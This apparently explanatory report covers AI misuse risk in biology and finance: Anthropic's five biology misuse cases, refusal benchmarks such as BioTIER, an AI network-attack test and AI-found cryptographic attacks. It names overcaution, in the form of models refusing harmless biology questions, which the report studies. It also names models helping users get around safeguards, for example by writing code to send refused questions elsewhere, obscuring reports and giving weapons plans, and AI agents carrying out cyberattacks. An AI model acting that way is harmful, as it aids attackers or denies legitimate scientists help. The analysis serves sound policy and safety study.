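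Most tests also use a substitute for making a weapon, since no responsible researcher would ask volunteers to make one. Some substitutes are poor. In one automated test, models must design DNA that would get past the checks made by companies that sell it. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to stop using the test because it doubts that a passing design would work in a real organism, and because the grading may reject some approaches that would work.

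The most useful missing study is a trial comparing trained biologists' laboratory work with and without AI. As of mid-2026, no such trial seems to have been published. The closest is an experiment OpenAI reported in December 2025, in which scientists tested changes that GPT-5 suggested to a routine, harmless procedure. The best combination of changes made the procedure 79 times as efficient. No comparison group worked without AI, so nobody knows how much of that improvement the scientists would have found themselves.

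A proper trial could give biologists harmless tasks from outside their speciality and let only half of them use AI. It would be expensive, because experts' time costs more than beginners' and the work takes weeks. The model tested would probably also be out of date before the results were published. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after it published its findings on Mythos 5.1.

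## Telling weapons work from legitimate biology

Trained biologists seem to gain more from AI than beginners do, and their questions are the hardest to judge because most of these biologists have good reasons to ask. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from parts of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A question about growing a virus or purifying a toxin is therefore weak evidence of why someone is asking.

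### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for work that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence about its own product. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

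The most elaborate case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Scientists call this gain-of-function research, and it can help them design vaccines. Anthropic was worried because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do this research at a military institute.

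Although the classifier had blocked every exchange, Anthropic's staff kept investigating and linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised the fact that they were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Its developer also set it up to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the network, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the new code for diverting biology questions, because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit the group's research documents, which emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost rather than those it had gained.

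Also in May, Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the United States who was using Claude to plan work on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Such viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. Research on how that might change could give early warning of a natural pandemic or help someone start a deliberate one. The researcher seemed to work at a credible institution, but used an anonymous email address and disguised their location. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, Claude helped with study design, data analysis and editing. The help all came from two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block the subject. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and the project at a very early stage, though the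 researcher's group probably had samples of the virus.

Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistics. It proposed research at a state-linked laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, particularly the genes they use to suppress the immune response. The classifier let the application through because it focused on weakening the virus. But research that identifies which genes to remove to weaken a virus also identifies genes that make it more harmful. Anthropic traced the account's logins to equipment shared with a group of accounts it had already banned.

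The remaining two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. In one, a researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to catalogue compounds from venomous animals and to build software for optimising them. The stated goal was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the compounds act on targets that cause paralysis. In the other, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, also with mostly medical aims, and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about the identity of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins. The classifier hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic had designed it to keep beginners away from known weapons, and these researchers were specialists working on new compounds.

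Anthropic could not settle the purpose of any of these projects. Sophisticated attackers do not announce that they want a weapon, so a user who says so is probably an amateur. The scientists on a project may not know its purpose either. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers on what was ultimately weapons work. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even a perfect lie detector would not have identified them as weapons researchers.

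The company could establish that both toxin researchers had evaded its regional restrictions, and it banned them for that. A rule about location is much easier to apply than a rule about intent, but it also excludes every honest scientist in the same country. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

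### Outside experts disagree about the cases

Some experts read the cases as evidence of weapons work. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who saw the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the findings supported the concern that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

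Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, though he considered gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, is even more doubtful. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes him as saying that "it is not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a weapons programme. All the pathogens are current public health threats somewhere in the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Armies also have ordinary reasons to study infectious disease; the US military, for example, funds such research to protect its troops. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to know the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, who funded the work, and whether there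 was other evidence that the country had a weapons programme. He accepts that hiding from Anthropic could be a sign of secret work, but it could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European colleagues.

Such research is easy to misread. According to Anthropic, the experiment proposed in the orthopoxvirus project would have weakened the virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system. But Gounder, a physician, summarises the project as an attempt to make the viruses better at evasion.

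Koblentz's reading fits the evidence better than Weber's, because nothing Anthropic published connects any of the five projects to a weapon. But that does not make the cases harmless, because American intelligence agencies believe several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, and scientists in such programmes might ask Claude for this kind of help.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Their main fear was that AI would help less skilled attackers, but the people in Anthropic's biology cases were all working scientists.

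### The transcripts scientists gave to The New York Times

Models have answered some questions that were clearly dangerous. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published in April 2026, is based on more than a dozen conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. The newspaper left out the most sensitive details.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for its maker. The chatbot produced a plan for making a pathogen resistant to treatment and releasing it on public transport, including points he had not thought to ask about. The company added some safeguards, but Relman considered them inadequate.

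Publicly available models did similar things. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared transcripts in which Google's Gemini ranked livestock diseases by the damage they could do and Claude produced a recipe for a new rodent toxin, which he thought a biologist could easily adapt to people. ChatGPT declined to help him model the spread of biological material from the air because the results would be "too easy to repurpose for harm", but it then modelled the spread of pollen over a city. Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research for instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received an 8,000-word answer that contained some errors.

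Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need in order to act. Google said its experts had found the information in Esvelt's Gemini chats to be public and harmless, but that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the pandemic virus. The change suggests that Google was not entirely comfortable with those answers, although a company might well block harmless answers as a precaution.

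The companies may be right that a beginner could not have used these answers. The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts. One of them, the bioweapons specialist Jens Kuhn, said the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people often find turning a virus into a weapon harder than making it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared an amateur making a virus to one taking apart and rebuilding a Swiss watch, but he too worried about experienced people using AI. Nobody tested whether the advice would work, so the transcripts are better evidence about refusals than about how much the answers would help an attacker.

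Real attackers might not need to look suspicious for long. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of trying to extract the poison ricin for an Islamic State attack. An investigator said the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, the information was already available online. If so, the AI tools probably added little, but the case suggests that would-be attackers do ask them for advice.

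### BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models answer dangerous questions and how often they refuse harmless ones, which transcripts cannot show. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three risk tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow set of most dangerous topics | Only specially vetted safety testers |
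| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including safe questions about sensitive subjects | Everyone |

The benchmark treats the user as a member of the general public, so a model should refuse all 398 prompts in the upper two tiers and answer all 144 in the lowest. The two groups are scored separately, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on the hazardous prompts and 0% on the harmless ones. The researchers gave each prompt to a model ten times and counted a refusal whether the model declined or a filter around it blocked the exchange.

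Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models between April and July 2026 and found that individual models refused from 5.6% to 96.4% of hazardous prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the Claude models that refused hazardous prompts most often. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives more recent figures, as does the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) for a new model called Beam.

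| Model | When tested | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 99% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spring or summer 2026 | 96% | 76% |
| Grok 4.7 | November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% |
| Beam | November 2026 | about 65% | 97% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | Spring or summer 2026 | 47% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | Spring or summer 2026 | 6% | 98–100% |

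Ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to the boundary. They cover subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons at a safe level, so the harmless score for Opus 5.5 does not mean that it refuses four in ten ordinary biology questions. Marshall and colleagues found that wrong refusals by two earlier Claude models clustered in these ten themes.

The benchmark's results also help explain the bird flu case. Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of the hazardous prompts and Sonnet 4 refused 28%, while Anthropic's strongest models at the time refused about 95%.

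The scores can change quickly after a model's release. Between May and July 2026, the share of hazardous prompts refused rose from 46% to 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 67% to 52% for GPT-5.5 and from 80% to 68% for Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. In the autumn, Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 57% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. SecureBio attributes both autumn changes to the filters around the models. Safety test results published at launch may therefore be out of date within weeks.

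The results for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are encouraging, because each model improved on one score with little loss on the other. Companies can evidently make their filters more accurate, not just stricter or looser. But a high score does not prove that a model is safe. Marshall and colleagues did not try to trick the models, hold longer conversations or use other languages, and they did not check whether the answers were correct. Most of the models also answered every prompt on one hazardous theme, which the researchers left unnamed.

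A user refused by a strict model can also try another one. The chikungunya platform used this approach when it sent refused questions elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, though its answers may be worse than a stronger model's.

BioTIER's questions are also fairly direct, and real projects can hide the dangerous part. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. The agents missed many of the hazards and also refused a significant share of the routine work. They responded to the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology, so they could refuse a harmless task because of a suspicious word, yet help with one involving a dangerous protein described only in a data file. This is another reason Claude might help edit a paper that describes an altered virus in terms of what it has lost.

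### Ten malicious conversations in a million

A filter can be very accurate and still be wrong about almost every conversation it flags. Suppose an AI service has a million conversations about biology, ten of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag nine malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever malicious users are rare.

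The filter catches nine of the ten malicious conversations. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000. The chance that a flagged conversation is malicious is therefore

9 / (9 + 10,000) = 0.09%,

or about 1 in 1,100. Catching all ten would barely change this. Reducing the false alarms has a much larger effect.

| Innocent conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged conversation is malicious |
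|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about 1 in 2 |

People could review the flagged conversations. If they also caught 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly suspected 1% of the innocent ones, about eight malicious and 100 innocent conversations would remain flagged, so roughly 1 in 13 would be malicious. But this assumes the reviewers can see something the filter missed. In Anthropic's five cases, investigators examined whole accounts, and in some cases thousands of messages, and still could not tell what the research was for.

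A flag is thus very weak evidence against a particular person. A company that banned everyone its filter flagged, or reported them all to the police, would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time in the first example. Refusing to answer is easier to justify because it does less harm to an innocent user. It makes sense if stopping one malicious conversation does more good than refusing about 1,100 honest ones does harm. This is clearly the case when the answer would bring a mass-casualty weapon much closer, but not when it would give an attacker almost no help.

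### What refusals cost researchers

The 1% in the example is an average over everyone who asks about biology, and the false alarms will not be spread evenly. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations are with scientists who study dangerous germs, including those who make vaccines and track outbreaks. If nearly all the false alarms fall on these scientists, the filter will refuse about half of their questions and almost none from students asking about photosynthesis.

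Models can also refuse harmless questions. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe a question about how a soap-like plant compound helps remove human cells from patients' samples, which makes a pathogen's DNA easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who had written the question, gave the Opus 5 answer 75% and the best open-weight answers 85%, one of which cost five cents. One question marked by one person is a very small test, but in this case the refusal protected nobody, because an attacker could have used the same open-weight models.

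OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would mostly affect legitimate users. Blocked questions go to a less capable model, so users usually get some answer. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced these diversions by about 85%, mostly for health and educational questions, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. If Fable's uplift is as large as Anthropic believes, the stricter approach makes more sense for Fable than for Opus 5.5's soap question.

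Nobody seems to know how much research these refusals prevent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that a refusal rate does not measure the harm done by turning away legitimate requests, and Marshall and colleagues list that harm as a subject for further study. A scientist who is refused and then asks a colleague loses perhaps an hour. A refusal could do much more harm during an outbreak, or to someone in a poor country with no specialist nearby.

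Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that a classifier cannot block the harmful work without also blocking beneficial work, and that it can safely offer its strongest biology abilities only to approved users. Checking who is asking adds information that the question lacks, and it would spare many honest scientists a refusal. But as Marshall and colleagues point out, intent is harder to verify than identity. Biopreparat virologists would have had real degrees, real laboratories and, in most cases, a sincere belief that their work was harmless.

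## Research findings that could be turned against the financial system

Bank engineers ask how their software could fail so that they can protect it, much as vaccine makers ask about viruses, so a dangerous question is as hard to recognise in finance as in biology. An attacker might look for a flaw in software that many banks share, a weakness in the cryptography that protects their messages, or a weakness in how markets behave. AI has already found previously unknown software flaws and cryptographic weaknesses. An attacker can often test such a finding on a private computer, without a laboratory, so a lack of tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than it is for amateur biologists.

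### Flaws in shared software

Banks, payment systems and the institutions that settle trades depend on outside suppliers and on long chains of commercial and open-source software, according to a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Two banks may use the same database software or rent computers from the same cloud company, so one flaw can expose both.

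Suppose 600 banks use the same component, and 95% of them install a fix in the first week after its release. An attacker who learns of the flaw from the announcement can still target 30 banks at the end of that week. An attacker who finds the flaw before anyone else can target all 600, because there is no fix to install. An original finding is therefore more useful to an attacker than a published one. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) also emphasizes the risk of sharing, focusing less on new types of attack than on how much damage each breach can do when firms rely on the same providers.

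*When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), published by the BIS, says the leading models can find critical flaws by themselves, write programs that exploit them, and carry out increasingly complex attacks. An attacker therefore needs less expertise, time and money. The same abilities also help a bank find its flaws before an attacker does. The ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, says in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that limited but broadly consistent data on real-world use show that models can find large numbers of flaws, a significant proportion of them of high or critical severity. But severity ratings mostly describe what an attacker could do with a flaw, and a bank may have put the faulty program where no outsider can reach it.

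In August, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks for the G20 countries, described cyber risk from frontier AI as the "most immediate concern" (Martin, 2026).

### A simulated company network

The best recent test of what a model can do against a whole network comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the results for the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

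The institute spent five months on Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models worked without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
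| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is convincing evidence of a high success rate on this particular network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, a kind of research the institute had not seen in its simulations before.

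The result does not mean that a customer could break into a bank for $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main reservations: the model's cyber safeguards were switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A bank's security staff might well have noticed something in 15 hours, although real intruders have often gone unnoticed for days. The test also measured what the model could do as an agent, so it provides little evidence about what a person could do with the same model's advice.

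### The lattice results

Financial institutions use encryption to keep account details secret and digital signatures to show that a payment instruction is genuine. Both depend on mathematical problems that are thought to be too hard to solve. Anyone who could forge a bank's signature could send payment instructions that other banks' computers would accept. A bank can often replace a faulty program in days, but replacing a cryptographic standard takes years because much of the world shares the same few.

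A large enough quantum computer would break many current cryptographic systems, because it uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. Nobody is known to have one that large, but the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements that are meant to resist it. Two of them are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy for someone with the secret key and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard for everyone else. The standards use *module lattices*, whose extra algebraic structure makes them efficient but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

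On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack that exploits it. Unreleased Claude models found the attack, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by an expert panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, describes it as a quantum algorithm that solves certain module-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. If each structured component of the lattice has size n, and the number of components is fixed, the number of steps is roughly

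n^(c × log n)

for some constant c. This eventually grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ, but "eventually" can be a long way off. The table compares the two, using an invented value of 16 for c and logarithms to base 2.

| n | An attack that takes 2ⁿ steps | An attack that takes n^(16 × log n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,304 |
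| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^4,096 |

The quasi-polynomial attack is far better in the bottom row but useless in the top row, where ML-KEM and ML-DSA fall. Both standards keep n at 256, and their stronger versions add components instead of making each one bigger. CIRG estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations (about 10^301) would be far too few to break their weakest versions this way. Older attacks need much less computation, but they are still far from practical.

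This is why the panel concluded that the standards still stand. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and also remained confident in the standards. Both want organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. A quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack on post-quantum cryptography requires, so a bank that delayed the move would be keeping the weaker system.

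The panel expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether it will ever become practical. Reassuringly, Anthropic also reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured kind is secure, and it asks AI companies to publish their failed attacks as well as their successful ones. The research was dual-use in an unusually direct way because it slightly weakened one family of systems while strengthening the case for another.

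Anthropic showed the results to several members of the panel on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The panel's assessment came out on the same day as the papers, so readers could immediately learn what the attack could not do. The procedure worked well, but this was an easy case because nobody could use the attack. The world's banks would need far more than two weeks to replace a standard that an attacker could break in practice.

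An earlier result came closer to practical use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affects systems in use. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK attack cut the expected work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. The two larger versions of HAWK also lost much of their safety margin, but attacking them remains impractical. Public review of new cryptography is meant to find such flaws before banks depend on it.

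Research that weakens cryptography may start with a question that isn't about cryptography. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are to solve. The improvement is slight, but these attacks run on ordinary computers. Someone who asked an AI whether the conjecture was true would look like a theorist, and nearly always would be one, so a filter would have no good reason to block the question.

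### Discoveries that officials have not described

On 2 December, US security agencies announced that several AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The same day, the National Security Agency told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems.

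Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government has not said which systems are affected and that the experts who could explain are keeping quiet. The problem resembles the one Bostrom imagined for Szilard, because naming the weak system would warn its users but also tell attackers where to look. But secrecy leaves a bank unable to decide what to replace first, and it may spend money on a system that was never in danger.

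The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the warning but was surprised by the urgency, since the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. A thief who copied a bank's encrypted customer records last year may be able to read them once someone can break the encryption, even if the bank switches to post-quantum algorithms now. Switching in time would still protect the bank from forged signatures, because a forgery works only if a computer still accepts the old kind of signature.

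Soghoian notes that by 7 December, Reuters had reported that the NSA had shut down AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. He thinks telling the companies to stop is unwise and won't work. A short pause could still be worthwhile if it gave people time to replace a system with a known weakness, but a long one would mainly stop the researchers most likely to report what they find.

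### How markets behave

Financial institutions also depend on people's behaviour. A bank lends out most of the money that customers deposit, so it cannot repay them if too many withdraw at once. Traders rely on prices to reflect what other people really want to buy and sell. An attacker who discovered a reliable way to start a panic or distort prices would not need to break into a computer system, and no software update could fix the weakness.

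Bank runs can be fast even without AI. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next. In 2025 two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, tested whether AI-generated rumours might start a run. About 60% of the 500 bank customers they surveyed said they would be at least somewhat likely to move their money after seeing such material. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, especially as moving a bank account takes effort and many deposits are insured. The study is also about cheap persuasion, which does not require an AI that can do original research.

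False news can move prices as well. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American share prices fell by nearly 1% before recovering within minutes. Someone who knew the timing in advance could have made money, but the financial system was never in danger.

The research on trading programs is more rigorous. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated a market in which programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and so earned more than competition would have allowed, although they did not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. In a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta, a program looking for profitable trades discovered market manipulation by itself. Both simulations show that the behaviour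 is possible, but real markets have many more participants, and exchanges and regulators watch for manipulation. Such collusion would make trading more expensive for everyone else, which is much less serious than a collapse. It is also closer to loss of control than to misuse, since the programs' owners did not intend it.

None of this work tests whether a person with a research-capable AI tool could find a new way to cause a crisis, and that would be hard to test. An attacker can try out a software flaw on a private copy of the program, and a mathematician can check an attack on a cipher with pencil and paper. Markets are more like biology than software in this respect. Nobody can make a private copy of the bond market, and a simulation depends on guesses about how people will react, so the first reliable test of an attack would be carrying it out.

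### What attackers have done with Claude

The strongest evidence about real attackers suggests that they now want AI to carry out attacks, not just answer questions. The Anthropic report that describes the five biology cases also covers cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, the AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen.

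Several cases are closely related to finance. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group took millions of payment card records from a technology provider and demanded a ransom. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. This breach is a small-scale example of the danger of shared suppliers. A Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked financial technology platforms stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. These attackers wanted data and money, and they benefit from a working financial system.

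The case most relevant to research involved a Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates and targeted about 50 organisations, some of them in finance. The group had Claude search for unknown software flaws around the clock, and one of its automated processes produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The members tested some of their discoveries in their own laboratory. Although agents did the searching, the result was a set of answers about other companies' software.

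Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique and that AI mainly made familiar attacks cheaper. But it also describes a lone activist who used a previously undocumented flaw in website software to get into at least four sites. Presumably the company means that the kinds of attack were familiar. If so, even attackers who find new flaws mostly use them in familiar kinds of attack.

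The cases cannot show how common misuse is when the AI only answers questions. The company chose them because they were notable, and says they are not typical. Investigators are also more likely to catch an agent that attacks dozens of companies and leaves a long trail of evidence than a person who asks one good question about a bank's software and looks like any other programmer.

### Whether answers would be enough

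AI that can take actions is probably much more useful to ordinary criminals than AI that only answers questions. Suppose a criminal working by hand can attack five companies a month, with a 2% chance of success each time. That is an average of 0.1 successful attacks a month. If good advice from AI doubled the chance of success, the average would rise to 0.2. AI agents no more skilled than the criminal, but able to attack 100 companies a month, would raise it to 2. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern in Anthropic's cases, where small groups and even individuals did work that would once have taken a team. Limiting AI to answering questions would remove most of that gain.

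Somebody who wants to damage the financial system has few useful targets, because only a few institutions are so important that stopping one would stop many others. Being able to attack 100 companies would therefore help such a person little, and repeated attempts on the same target give its security staff more chances to notice. One flaw that nobody else knows about could be very useful, and an AI can provide a flaw in its answer to a question. Several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report came from operations in which a person directed every step, although the AI often carried out the steps.

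The attacker would still need to get into the network, learn how its systems fit together, and do damage before anyone intervened. Skilled people can do this without modern AI. In 2016 thieves who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank tried to steal almost $1 billion and got away with $81 million. A government with a skilled team might need only the finding, but a lone amateur would need the agent too. In biology, too, the evidence suggests that answers help trained people most.

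Cryptography is the field where an answer alone comes closest to being enough for an attack, because the method of attack is itself mathematics. Even so, the lattice attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has, and a thief who could forge signatures would still need access to a network that accepted them. AI agents can also help produce the answer. According to The Hacker News, a system of several agents took about 60 hours to produce the HAWK result, with a human researcher involved. Those agents did research and did not attack any bank. A company could sell the same service as a tool, and customers would see only their question and the answer.

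In financial markets, an AI's answer might be a trading strategy or a rumour. The tools for acting on either already exist, since trading programs place orders without human help and social networks spread messages. The attacker would still need a lot of money or a large audience, which AI advice does not supply.

If an AI service were limited to answering questions, a person carrying out an attack by hand would have to keep returning for the next step, giving the company more chances to notice. But Anthropic found attackers using free, publicly available frameworks that connect a model to hacking tools and automate the steps, which makes the limit easy to undo. If the model is open-weight, nobody monitors the questions either.

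## How a financial attack would spread and what would contain it

An attack that stops one bank becomes a systemic problem if the disruption spreads until the financial system can no longer move payments, hold savings and make loans. Economists call the chance of this *systemic risk*. Cyberattacks have rarely come close to causing such a failure, mostly because the rest of the system kept working while one firm recovered. The main fear about AI is that it will let attackers hit many firms at once.

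### Why shared suppliers matter

Suppose 20 important banks each have a 1% chance of an outage on any given day. If the outages are independent, five or more banks will be down on the same day about once in 2,000 years. Now suppose ten of the banks use the same supplier, which fails one day in 1,000. Those ten will be down together about once every three years. The numbers are invented, but they show why regulators worry so much about suppliers.

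A supplier can cause disruption without failing completely. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) mentions that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could affect several institutions at once. It is sensible for each bank to disconnect from a supplier that may have been hacked, but every disconnection stops more payments.

### A missed payment

Banks hold only part of the cash they need for each day's payments and rely on incoming payments for the rest. If one bank's computers fail and it can't send payments, the banks expecting that money can run short even if their own computers are working.

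Suppose Bank A must pay Bank B £100 million, B must pay Bank C £90 million, and C must pay its customers £70 million. B has £30 million in cash and C has £20 million. An attack then stops A from sending anything.

| Payment | Amount due | Missing if each bank pays what it can | Missing if B keeps its cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | £100m | £100m | £100m |
| B to C | £90m | £60m | £90m |
| C to its customers | £70m | £20m | £50m |

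If each bank pays what it can, the shortage shrinks at every step because the banks' own cash absorbs some of it. But B doesn't know when A will be back, so it may keep its £30 million. That would more than double the shortage for C's customers.

Nobody has lost any money yet, since A still has its £100 million. A central bank could stop the chain by lending B £60 million until A recovers. If the attack had also stopped B from sending payments, that loan would not help, and the central bank would have to lend C £50 million directly. With dozens of banks down, it might struggle to find out which banks were short of money.

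### Doubt, withdrawals and forced sales

A late payment does limited damage if everyone knows it is coming, but doubt about the records does more. If an attacker has altered A's accounts, A may not know whom it owes, and B can't be sure of ever getting its £100 million. Other banks might refuse A's payment instructions even after its computers restart.

Customers may also panic. In one ESRB scenario, customers of smaller banks move their savings to larger ones because they fear an attack, even though most banks have suffered only minor losses. In the ESRB's most severe scenario, a hostile state disrupts payment and settlement systems while spreading false information to increase the panic.

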